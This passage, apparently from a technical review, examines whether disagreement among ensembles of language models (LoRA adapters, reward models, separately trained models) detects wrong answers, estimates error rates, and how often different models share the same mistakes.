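LoRA ensembles start at a disadvantage, because shared training reduces disagreement. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured by how much, using character-level models that split partway through training and continued on the same remaining data in different orders. They compared the resulting spread with that of models trained separately from the beginning. If f is the fraction of training that the members share, then

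share of spread lost ≈ 0.857 × f^0.445

A pair of models that shares half of its training saves a quarter of the total work but loses 0.857 × 0.735, or 63%, of its disagreement. Sharing nine tenths removes 0.857 × 0.954, or 82%. The early part of training matters a lot, since sharing only the first tenth removes about 31%.

The fit uses five small model sizes, with one shared starting model at each. The latest branching point was 62.5% of the way through training, so the figure for nine tenths is an extrapolation. Members that shared all of their training would be identical and lose all of their spread, but the formula gives a loss of 86%, so it must fail as the shared fraction approaches 100%.

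Training only adapters reduces the spread even further. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues froze the models at the 62.5% point and trained pairs of LoRA adapters on the remaining data. These pairs had two to four times less spread than models that branched at the same point and continued training all their weights, and only about 9% to 18% of the spread of fully independent pairs. Increasing the adapters' rank never raised their spread to half that of the fully trained branches. The adapters also used different optimizer settings, so their small size may not fully explain the difference.

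This drop in disagreement did not come from better predictions. Even after pooling, the adapter pairs had a higher loss than a single model that had continued training normally. In the earlier example, suppose that the members' average loss stays at 2.30 nats and the floor at 2.00, but the members keep only 15% of their spread. The visible part falls from 0.05 to 0.0075 nats, which is 2.5% of the epistemic uncertainty, still 0.30 nats.

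In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) studied a robotics ensemble whose members shared a frozen vision system. When the floor under the robot became slippery, prediction error rose to 2.79 times its normal level, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its normal level.

Some evidence looks more favourable to adapters. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Mühlematter and others that reports good diversity in LoRA ensembles for classification. But that paper compared them with other fine-tuned models that shared one pretrained base, so the two results are compatible. Adapters may be as diverse as anything else built on a single base model and still be much less diverse than separately pretrained models.

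Training the members to disagree does not seem to help much either. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded one model of a pair for predictions that differed from the other's. The spread more than doubled, but the members' average loss rose by 93% to 106% of the added spread, so pooling brought almost no extra gain. Most of the new disagreement was about errors that the reward had introduced.

### Large models as ensembles

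Disagreement may also shrink because each large model already does some internal averaging. Kirsch (2024) calls this shrinkage *epistemic uncertainty collapse* in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, and starts the argument with ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles.

Take prompt C from the earlier example, where the five members' probabilities of refusing range from 0.02 to 0.98 and average 0.50. Now replace each member with the average of a thousand models from the same training process, and suppose that this process also gives 0.50 on average. Each of the five new members will refuse with a probability close to 0.50, so prompt C will look just like prompt B. The mutual information falls from 0.63 bits to almost zero, although the underlying models differ as much as they did before. Kirsch describes this with the chain rule for mutual information:

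total disagreement = disagreement between groups + disagreement within groups

As the groups grow, nearly all of the disagreement moves inside them, where a comparison of the groups' outputs cannot detect it.

The result above is mathematical. Kirsch hypothesises that a single wide network behaves similarly, because its layers average over many units that act like small models. Some experiments fit the hypothesis. In ensembles of ten networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, mutual information fell as the networks got wider, while accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch also selected ten different subsets of weights from one of the widest networks. Used as an ensemble, these sub-networks disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the full width.

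Kirsch acknowledges that other explanations are possible. Wider digit networks were also slightly better at telling digits from pictures of clothing, so a lower disagreement score did not worsen the ranking there. None of the experiments used language models.

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, prove a related result for simplified networks in which training adjusts only the last layer. If the networks have more adjustable weights than training examples, the average of infinitely many of them makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide network. The variance among members is then the expected squared difference between a member and the infinitely wide network. On this account, disagreement on a question indicates that a bigger model would probably answer differently. It does not measure how far the answer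 is from the truth, because a bigger model trained on the same flawed data could be wrong in the same way.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured disagreement in language models and found that it falls as model size increases, consistent with Kirsch, but the fall is gradual and the members' error falls faster. "Collapse" therefore seems too strong a word for language models at the sizes tested so far. Raw disagreement scores are not comparable between a small model and a large one, because a lower score on the larger model may reflect better knowledge, more internal averaging, or both.

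### Applying the split to refusals

These experiments measured average loss over all the tokens in ordinary text, not refusal, and they used pretrained models that had not yet learned to decline harmful requests. Chat models learn this mostly during fine-tuning, so adapters that each learn it separately might disagree more about refusing than the late-branching law suggests. If the adapters all start from a model that already refuses, they might disagree less.

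The split does apply to a refusal decision if someone supplies the correct label. On prompt A, all five members refuse with probabilities between 0.97 and 0.99, and the geometric spread is 0.0011 nats. If refusing is correct, the members' average loss is 0.02 nats. If the prompt is the harmless question about the Python process, refusing is wrong and the average loss is 3.97 nats, about 200 times as high, but the spread is still 0.0011 nats.

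## Experiments on fine-tuned ensembles: does disagreement find wrong answers?

Disagreement can be useful even if it misses most of a model's error, provided it is higher on the questions that the ensemble gets wrong. Most experiments test this prompt by prompt, checking whether a disagreement score ranks wrong answers above right ones. Other studies test whether the overall disagreement on a test set predicts the error rate. If it does, a developer could estimate a model's accuracy without anyone marking its answers.

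### Reward models

An early test on fine-tuned language models was discouraging. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) studied ensembles of *reward models*, which score a text by how much people would like it and are used to train chatbots. The data were pairs of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts, with each pair labeled to show which summary a person preferred. To make each ensemble member, Gleave and Irving copied a small pretrained model, replaced its last layer with a random one that outputs a score, and fine-tuned all the weights on a different random half of the pairs. They measured disagreement as the variance of the members' probabilities that a person would prefer the first summary.

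Their main experiment was on *active learning*, where the model picks the examples for people to label next. If disagreement shows what a model has not learned, labelling the pairs with the most disagreement should teach it more than labelling random ones. The program drew 16 unlabelled pairs at random, chose the one with the highest variance, and revealed its label, repeating this until it had used 4,096 labels. The resulting models were no more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen pairs. Two other selection rules also failed to beat random choice, including one that picked the pair whose predicted probability was closest to 50%.

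One possible explanation for this result is that all the pairs were about equally worth labelling, in which case no rule could have helped. Another is that noise in people's preferences between summaries may have hidden any benefit, since even the largest model, trained on all the data, matched only 65% of the test labels. So Gleave and Irving ran a second experiment in which they knew the true probabilities. They trained one model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the truth. Then they trained ensembles on labels sampled from those predictions and checked whether the members disagreed more on the pairs where the ensemble was further from the truth.

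Disagreement tracked error, but only somewhat. The rank correlation between them, which is 1 if they put the pairs in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated, rose from 0.25 with three ensemble members to 0.36 with 42. That was the highest correlation in any condition, and squaring it gives 0.13, so disagreement accounted for at most about 13% of the variation in error. Larger models did slightly better, and giving each member different data made no significant difference.

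The ensembles' averaged predictions were nevertheless well calibrated. Gleave and Irving suspect that the correlation was weak because the members all started from one pretrained model and were too alike. They cite a 2017 paper by Christiano and others in which a similar selection rule helped on about three quarters of a set of simulated robotics tasks and Atari games. They acknowledge that summarization is a narrow task and that choosing from a fixed pool of pairs may understate the value of active learning.

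*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, using newer and mostly larger models. Two are ensembles, one of eight LoRA adapters and one of 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model. The third, *dropout*, runs one model 20 times, switching off random parts of its final layers each time. The fourth estimates the uncertainty of a single final layer mathematically.

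Ensemble members can have the same preferences but different raw reward scores. Reward models learn only from differences between scores, so one member could give every text five extra points without changing any preference. This offset would affect the variance of the raw scores, making it a misleading measure of disagreement. *RewardUQ* therefore trains its ensembles with a penalty that keeps each member's scores centred on zero. Gleave and Irving avoided the problem by comparing preference probabilities.

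No method was consistently best, and the choice of base model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that freeze the language model did well when that model had already been fine-tuned as a reward model on about 26 million comparisons, but they did worse than LoRA adapters and dropout when it was a general-purpose model. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose models, so some of them probably understate what these methods can do. This applies less to Gleave and Irving, who fine-tuned all the weights.

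It is hard to tell from these results how well disagreement finds errors, because the main score also rewards accuracy. Each method gives every text a range of plausible rewards, and a prediction counts as confident if the ranges of the two texts do not overlap. If T predictions are right and F are wrong, and CT and CF of these are confident, then

score = CT / (T + 0.2 F) − CF / (F + 0.2 T)

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right and is confident about 40 of its right answers and 4 of its wrong ones. Its confident predictions are 91% accurate, and its score is 40/84 − 4/36 = 0.365. A second model, equally accurate but confident about everything, scores 80/84 − 20/36 = 0.397. The second model scores higher even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Changing the weight from 0.2 to 0 would give the first model 0.3 and the second 0. *RewardUQ* discusses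 this trade-off at length and presents 0.2 as a compromise between accuracy and confidence. It includes no active-learning experiment, so the negative result from 2022 has not been overturned, though that result comes from small models and a single task.

### The first LoRA ensembles

Early work on LoRA ensembles mainly measured accuracy and calibration. Wang and colleagues tested an ensemble of five LLaMA-13b adapters on six sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured calibration by the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across predictions grouped by confidence. On commonsense questions, the ensemble was 83% accurate with a calibration error of 0.06. An ensemble that fine-tuned only the last layer was 52% accurate, and dropout was only slightly better than a single adapter.

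The results were much worse on science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark, with only 411 training examples. The ensemble was 41% accurate and had a calibration error of 0.40. If all of that error was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 80%. Ensembling usually reduced overconfidence, but controlling it often required a strong penalty on the adapters' weights, which tended to lower accuracy.

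Wang and colleagues also tested whether the ensemble could detect questions from outside its training subject. In some settings the AUROC was about 0.5 or lower. They suspect this is because a model that can answer unfamiliar questions is unlikely to be uncertain about them. They used the highest averaged probability as the score, so this did not test disagreement.

Balabanov and Linander fine-tuned five adapters for Mistral-7b and plotted mutual information, which measures disagreement, against predictive entropy, separately for right and wrong answers. When adapters trained on commonsense questions answered the MMLU science questions, many of the wrong answers had high entropy but low mutual information. The ensemble members were unsure in the same way, as on prompt B in the earlier example.

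With longer training, the adapters began to overfit, and mutual information rose more on the wrong answers than on the right ones. The strength of the signal therefore depends partly on when training stops, but longer training also made the ensembles more overconfident.

In another experiment, Balabanov and Linander fine-tuned the adapters on the science questions. The adapters' mutual information was then higher on new science questions than on commonsense or social-science questions, which they had not been trained on. Balabanov and Linander attribute this to science questions being harder for this kind of model. Disagreement in this experiment seems to have tracked difficulty more than unfamiliarity. They used AUROC to compare datasets, not to measure how well either score finds errors.

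### Five adapters on three base models

Manchingal and colleagues measured how well the scores find errors. They fine-tuned five adapters on each of three base models: Google's Gemma-2-9B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. They then calculated the AUROC of several scores for telling questions the model got wrong from those it got right, and for telling corrupted inputs from intact ones. If a question came with a passage or a supporting fact, they corrupted only that. Otherwise they replaced the question.

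CoQA consists of conversational questions about a passage. TriviaQA consists of trivia questions, which the models answered both with a passage and without one ("closed book"). OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge are multiple-choice science questions, and the adapters for ARC-Challenge had trained only on OpenBookQA. The results for Gemma were:

| Dataset | Wrong answers: predictive entropy | Wrong answers: mutual information | Corrupted inputs: predictive entropy | Corrupted inputs: mutual information |
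| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoQA | 0.806 | 0.723 | 0.830 | 0.854 |
| TriviaQA, with passage | 0.847 | 0.787 | 0.683 | 0.723 |
| TriviaQA, closed book | 0.777 | 0.706 | 0.693 | 0.699 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.944 | 0.941 | 0.766 | 0.767 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.834 | 0.815 | 0.742 | 0.702 |

Disagreement finds wrong answers much better than chance. On CoQA, a random wrong answer has higher mutual information than a random right one 72% of the time. But the same ensemble's predictive entropy does better on all five datasets, and on CoQA it is higher for the wrong answer 81% of the time. Mutual information is predictive entropy minus the members' average entropy, so the subtraction removes something that helps find errors.

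An ensemble may not be necessary to find wrong answers on the three open-ended datasets. The entropy of the original Gemma model, with no adapters, predicted that model's own errors with AUROCs of 0.786, 0.850 and 0.729, all higher than those of the ensemble's mutual information. This comparison is only rough, because the original model and the ensemble get different questions wrong. On the multiple-choice datasets, the ensemble's mutual information was clearly better at predicting errors than the original model's entropy.

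Manchingal and colleagues also tested a substitute for an ensemble that needs less training: they trained one adapter and sampled 20 random variations of its weights. Two versions scored 0.812 and 0.822 on detecting CoQA errors, slightly above the five adapters' predictive entropy. They were much worse at detecting the replaced questions in ARC-Challenge, with AUROCs of 0.512 and 0.528, compared with 0.742 for the five adapters. Training several adapters separately seems to help more with detecting changed inputs than with detecting ordinary mistakes.

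On corrupted inputs, mutual information is ahead on four of the five Gemma datasets, though two of those leads are smaller than 0.01. The other base models show a similar pattern:

| Base model | CoQA: predictive entropy | CoQA: mutual information | TriviaQA with passage: predictive entropy | TriviaQA with passage: mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 0.837 | 0.863 | 0.817 | 0.824 |
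| Gemma | 0.830 | 0.854 | 0.683 | 0.723 |
| Qwen | 0.797 | 0.786 | 0.749 | 0.836 |

The original models' entropy was lower in all six cases, and for Qwen it was close to chance (0.557 and 0.528).

Some of these differences could easily be noise. Each open-ended test had 250 intact and 250 corrupted prompts, which gives an AUROC near 0.85 a standard error of about 0.02. The Gemma ensemble got about 55 of the 250 intact CoQA questions wrong, so its AUROC for detecting wrong answers has a standard error of about 0.04. The two scores use the same prompts and adapters, so the difference between them is less noisy than either score. The gap of 0.083 on CoQA errors is therefore probably real, especially since the difference goes in the same direction across datasets. The leads on corrupted inputs are less certain, except for Qwen's on TriviaQA.

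Manchingal and colleagues compare mutual information with entropy on the models' own errors only for Gemma. The evidence for Llama and Qwen is indirect. Predictive entropy gives the higher accuracy at 80% coverage on more datasets than mutual information does.

### Why the two scores do better at different things

One likely reason is that the adapters share the same pretraining, so they often make similar, high-entropy predictions on the same questions. Many errors should then come with high entropy but little disagreement, as in Balabanov and Linander's science questions. Predictive entropy detects these errors, while mutual information mostly misses them because it measures only disagreement.

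Another reason is that the adapters sometimes disagree about things unrelated to correctness. Both scores use only the first token of the answer. In the Diwali example, the Llama adapters agreed on the correct answer but split between "special" and "Special". If all other tokens are counted as one option, the mutual information is about 0.49 bits, not far below the 0.63 bits of prompt C. Differences in capitalization also add to predictive entropy, but they can make up most of the mutual information because it measures only disagreement.

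The results fit this second explanation well. Mutual information trails by only 0.003 and 0.019 on the multiple-choice datasets, where the first token is the letter of an option and spelling hardly matters, but by 0.060 to 0.083 on the open-ended datasets. Shared doubt alone would not obviously produce this pattern, since members can share doubts about multiple-choice questions too.

A further comparison gave a similar result. Manchingal and colleagues computed their own score for first tokens and then for whole meanings. The score is one minus the lowest probability that any adapter gives to the leading answer. Using meanings instead of first tokens raised the AUROC for detecting wrong answers in all nine combinations of base model and open-ended dataset, by 0.026 to 0.247. The largest gain was for Qwen on closed-book TriviaQA, from 0.536 to 0.783.

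When computed over meanings, this score detected Gemma's errors best on CoQA (0.844) and closed-book TriviaQA (0.833), and tied for best on TriviaQA with the passage (0.850). One reason may be that it responds both to disagreement between the adapters and to doubt they all share. It would mark both prompt B and prompt C as uncertain, whereas mutual information is high only for C.

Mutual information is slightly better than predictive entropy at detecting corrupted inputs, in which the passage doesn't match the question. Predictive entropy can raise a false alarm on an intact input because the answer has several acceptable wordings or the question is hard for every adapter. Mutual information subtracts much of this ordinary uncertainty. When the passage doesn't match the question, the input is unlike what the adapters were trained to handle, and their different settings and data may lead to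 different responses. This would explain the small advantage of mutual information, but no experiment in the paper isolates the cause.

Ensembles can also answer correctly when the input is corrupted. With the wrong passage, their leading answers were right only 12% to 14% of the time on CoQA, but 56% to 67% of the time on TriviaQA, probably because the models could answer many of the TriviaQA questions without the passage. Withholding every answer to a corrupted TriviaQA prompt would therefore withhold more right answers than wrong ones.

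### Estimating the error rate of a whole test set

A developer may want to know how often a model is wrong on a new set of questions without knowing which answers are wrong. Under one condition, the rate at which two independent training runs disagree with each other exactly equals the error rate of each run.

The condition is that the runs' votes are calibrated. For example, answers given by 75% of all possible training runs must be right 75% of the time. Suppose a large number of runs answer 100 questions. On 60 questions, all the runs give the same answer, and it is right. On the other 40, three quarters of the runs give one answer and a quarter give another. If the votes are calibrated, the majority answer is right on 30 of these and the minority answer on 10.

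A typical run then makes 15 errors. It has a 25% chance of being wrong on each of the 30 questions where the majority is right, and a 75% chance on each of the 10 where the minority is right, which gives 7.5 errors from each group. Two runs disagree on a split question if one gives the majority answer and the other the minority answer, with probability 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375. Over 40 questions, that makes 15 disagreements.

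This holds in general. Let q_k be the share of runs that give answer k to a question. Then, averaging over questions,

disagreement rate = average of (1 − Σₖ q_k²)

error rate = average of (1 − q_correct)

If the votes are calibrated, answer k is correct with probability q_k, and q_correct equals q_k when it is. The average of q_correct is therefore the average of Σₖ q_k², so the two rates are equal.

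The equality is only between the totals. All 40 split questions have the same amount of disagreement, including the 10 where most runs are wrong, so disagreement does not distinguish those 10 from the other 30.

The main objection is that calibration tends to fail when the questions differ from the training data, which is when a developer most needs an estimate. Suppose the votes on 100 new questions split exactly as before, but 15 of the 60 unanimous answers are wrong. Two runs still disagree on 15 questions, but each run now makes 30 errors. The developer would expect 85% accuracy and get 70%. Checking the calibration would require the correct answers, and with those the developer could measure the error rate directly.

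LoRA ensembles do show this kind of failure, though the evidence concerns the adapters' probabilities, not the votes of many runs. Manchingal and colleagues grouped multiple-choice answers by confidence and checked whether each group's accuracy lay between the adapters' average lowest and highest probabilities. It did for 13 of 14 groups on OpenBookQA, which the adapters had trained on, and for 11 of 16 on ARC-Challenge, which they had not. In the other six groups, accuracy was below the average lowest probability. Gemma's most confident group contained 83% of the ARC-Challenge questions. In that group, the adapters' lowest probability for the chosen answer averaged 0.97, but only 95% of the answers were right.

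That is a small discrepancy, and ARC-Challenge is fairly similar to OpenBookQA. Wang and colleagues found a calibration error of 0.40 on MMLU science questions, which shows how large the problem can be when there is little training data, even without a change of subject.

### Agreement-on-the-line

A later method works even when agreement does not equal accuracy. On many benchmarks, when researchers plot many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on a new kind of data, the points fall close to a straight line. Finding this line requires labels for both datasets. Measuring how often pairs of models agree requires no labels, and for many networks trained from scratch, the agreement rates fall on the same line, a pattern called *agreement-on-the-line*.

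The line appears after a transformation, Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. With slope a and intercept b, the two relationships are

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

Φ⁻¹(agreement on new data) = a × Φ⁻¹(agreement on familiar data) + b

Suppose that one pair of models agrees on 90% of the familiar questions and 78% of the new ones, and another pair agrees on 80% and 63%. On a probit scale, the line through these two points has a slope of 1 and an intercept of about −0.5. A model with 84% accuracy on the familiar questions should have about 69% on the new ones. The estimate uses labels for the familiar questions, so it can tolerate some shared errors as long as agreement falls in step with accuracy.

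*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests whether this works when all the models are fine-tuned from a single base, since such models might agree too much. The experiments compare three sources of variety. In the first, each model gets a new output layer, or *head*, with its own random starting weights. In the second, only the order of the training data differs. In the third, each model trains on a different random 10% of the data. The language models were 450 fine-tuned versions of GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M, both small by 2024 standards.

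The table gives the average error of the estimates, as a percentage of the true score. The first row is for CLIP, an image model, with only the head trained. The second and third rows are for models that were trained to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and then tested on Amazon reviews or Reddit posts. The last row is for models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, tested on sentences from a different source than the training data.

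| New data | Random heads | Data order | Data subsets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distorted images | 14.6% | 37.0% | 35.9% |
| Amazon reviews | 6.3% | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Reddit posts | 3.5% | 9.6% | 13.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 11.7% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

If the true score on Amazon reviews is 60, an error of 6.3% is about 4 points. Random heads gave the best estimates in every row, and only they reliably put agreement and accuracy on the same line. With the other two sources, accuracy fell on the new data, but pairs of models agreed almost as often as they did on the familiar data, so the estimates were too high. Networks trained from scratch for much longer showed agreement-on-the-line with any of the three sources.

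This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues, who found that data order contributed more to a LoRA ensemble than random starting values did. But they varied the starting values of the adapters, not of a new head, and they measured gains in accuracy and calibration. An ensemble can be varied enough to improve its average prediction even if its agreement falls more slowly than its accuracy.

Even when Gleave and Irving gave every ensemble member a new random output layer, disagreement had a correlation of only 0.36 with error on individual pairs. Estimating accuracy over a whole dataset is easier, because mistakes about single questions can cancel out. Random output layers are also hard to use with chatbots, which normally keep the output layer from pretraining, so fine-tuning adds no new layer to randomize.

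Developers can sometimes tell without labels that they should not use agreement-on-the-line. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals, neither the models' accuracies nor their rates of agreement fell on a line, and measuring agreement requires no labels. A straight line of agreement is not enough to justify using the method, though, because varying the data order or data subset also produced straight lines, but with the wrong slope.

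The other way to get enough variety was to fine-tune several different base models. On the language tasks, agreement and accuracy again fell on the same line, even though the base models were trained on different text collections.

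## Comparing separately trained models: disagreement and shared mistakes

Fine-tuning several base models adds variety to an ensemble, but researchers can also compare models that different developers trained from scratch, without fine-tuning them. LoRA adapters inherit the knowledge gaps of the one pretrained model they share, whereas a Google model and an Alibaba model learned from different selections of text, so their gaps may differ. The comparison needs only written answers, so it also works for commercial models whose developers don't share their probabilities.

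Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) write in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* that the models in such a group should cover a range of plausible answers without being near-copies of one another. They should also be about equally good, because each gets the same weight. The team tried more complex ways to meet these conditions, but Hamidieh says in MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* that using models from different companies worked best.

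### Similarity to itself and to other models

The method samples several answers to a question from each model and compares their meanings. A separate model converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their lists. Let S_self be the average similarity among one model's own answers, and S_cross the average similarity between its answers and those of the other models. There are three scores:

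inconsistency = 1 − S_self

disagreement = S_self − S_cross

total = inconsistency + disagreement = 1 − S_cross

Hamidieh and colleagues call these aleatoric, epistemic and total uncertainty. The first name is questionable, since a model that doesn't know an answer may also give a different one each time. Some made-up values show how the scores behave:

| One model's answers | Other models' answers | S_self | S_cross | Inconsistency | Disagreement | Total |
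| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the same | The same | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Always the same | Different | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Varied | Varied | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

Sampling one model repeatedly cannot distinguish the first row from the second. Disagreement identifies the second row but misses the third, much as mutual information misses prompt B in the earlier example. The total is high for both rows. S_self cancels out of the total, which therefore measures only how much a model's answers differ from the other models' answers.

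### Results on ten tasks

Hamidieh and colleagues tested five chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights: Gemma-2-9B, Granite-3.0-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used the first 100 prompts from each of ten tasks, and a larger Llama model judged the answers against reference answers. To keep the comparison fair, they computed inconsistency from ten answers per question by one model, and the total score from two answers per question by each of the five.

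In the third of cases where a model's own answers were most consistent, disagreement between models was higher for wrong answers than for right ones, and the gap shrank as the model's own answers varied more. The gap was also clear in the most consistent 5% of cases. Some earlier methods used other models only when the first model was inconsistent, so they would have skipped these cases.

The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers, averaged over the five models. The translation row averages the paper's model-by-model results, because the much lower figures in one of its summary tables do not match them.

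| Task | Inconsistency | Disagreement | Total | Gain of total over inconsistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA (combining facts from several documents) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| CoQA (conversational questions) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| WMT16 (German to English translation) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| XSum (news summaries) | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| NQ-open (real users' questions) | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
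| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| AmbigQA (partly ambiguous questions) | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| QASPER (questions on scientific papers) | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.02 |

Disagreement alone was barely better than guessing on six of the ten tasks. This resembles the results for LoRA adapters, where predictive entropy was better than mutual information for detecting wrong answers.

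Two of the three largest gains rest on very few mistakes. On CoQA and the translation task, each model got only 3 to 9 of the 100 prompts wrong. HotpotQA is better evidence, with 29 to 42 wrong answers per model.

The score helps little where correct answers can differ in meaning, as on TruthfulQA, because models can disagree without any being wrong. Across the tasks, disagreement worked better where the models tended to get the same questions right (a correlation of 0.72), because the score depends on the models agreeing when they are right.

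Disagreement can also mislead when one model is better than the rest. Llama was the most accurate of the five on GSM8K, and its disagreement score there had an AUROC of 0.35, so its right answers tended to get higher disagreement scores than its wrong ones. The total score did worse than inconsistency for Llama (0.63 against 0.73), probably because weaker models often contradicted it when it was right. But on TriviaQA, the total score still beat inconsistency for a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights when the other models had only 7 to 9 billion.

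Taking more samples from one model did not close the gap. In a separate test on TriviaQA, inconsistency over 20 answers from one model had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.84, compared with 0.84 to 0.93 for the total score using one answer from each of five models. When Hamidieh and colleagues replaced the other developers' models with copies of the first model that had random noise in their weights, the gains were smaller overall. They did not test LoRA ensembles, so the advantage over fine-tuned copies is plausible but unmeasured.

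The total score was modestly better than inconsistency for deciding which answers to withhold. At 80% coverage, it raised accuracy by at most 3 percentage points, and it slightly lowered accuracy on GSM8K and TruthfulQA.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use a comparison that takes less compute and needs only one answer. They feed the first model's answer to a second model and measure how improbable its tokens are under that model. On MMLU, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73 over 15 pairs of models, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. The score rose sharply when only the first model was wrong. But when Qwen2.5-7B was used to check Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.42, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own entropy reached 0.85. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to similar gaps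 in the two models' knowledge.

### How often models make the same mistake

Similar gaps are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the average over all pairs was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked at random among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

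More accurate models shared more of their mistakes. The regression for the first leaderboard predicts a rate of 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Being from the same company adds only about 2 percentage points on that leaderboard and about 7 on the other. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy and uses the models' probabilities.

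Random picking is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Models may also favour certain answer letters. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that such a preference was the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models after accounting for overall skill, although it depended on one small model. Errors in the answer key could also explain part of the trend with accuracy, because accurate models that agree on the right answer will appear to share a mistake when the key is wrong.

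Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a given Claude model both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time. To control for letter preferences, Ding calculated how often they would match if each model's wrong letters were spread randomly over the questions, which gave 27% to 38%. Each comparison rests on only 12 to 15 shared misses, and the difference was not statistically significant for Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three Claude models.

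Models also fail on the same questions when they are not given answer options. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, whereas the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2%. However, models can all fail on a problem while giving many different wrong answers, in which case comparing their answers would still reveal that something was wrong.

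When models make numerical estimates, their errors are often in the same direction. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports on 15 small models that made rough estimates of quantities. With the influence of extreme cases reduced, the errors of pairs of models had an average correlation of 0.64 to 0.67. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions. Correlated forecast errors are weaker evidence of shared ignorance, because even ideal forecasters would all err in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

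### Accuracy and independence

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate two causes of shared mistakes. They ask two models to judge the same claims and define *false agreement* as the share of false claims that both accept. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between these errors, then

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

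The first term is the overlap expected from independent errors, and the second comes from their correlation. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both models would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. A correlation of 0.36 raises this overlap to 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers the overlap only to 8.2%, while reducing both error rates to 15% and keeping the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 6.8%.

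Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion weights, on five sets of claims. They took each model's verdict both from the probability it gave to answering "Yes" and from *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity. When both methods accepted the same share of claims, false agreement was 13.3% for the "Yes" probabilities and 9.1% for one type of probe. Almost all of the improvement came from the probes' higher accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as those from the "Yes" probabilities.

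Pairing models from different families did little to reduce false agreement. With the same type of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but false agreement was nearly the same (9.8% and 8.9%). With the other type, false agreement was slightly higher across families (8.9% against 8.4%). False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% for individual pairs, so a developer who wants one model to check another should measure that pair. On average, disagreement exposed about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors.

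A consistency check can prove some shared errors without knowing the right answers. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, a model accepts both the statement that 61 is smaller than 72 and the statement that it is larger. One of these must be false, so two models that accept both share an error. If both models accept only the false statement, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error. On three of the datasets, typically 8% to 37% of the claims that two models agreed on were false, judging by their "Yes" probabilities, and the check could prove only 2% to 11%.

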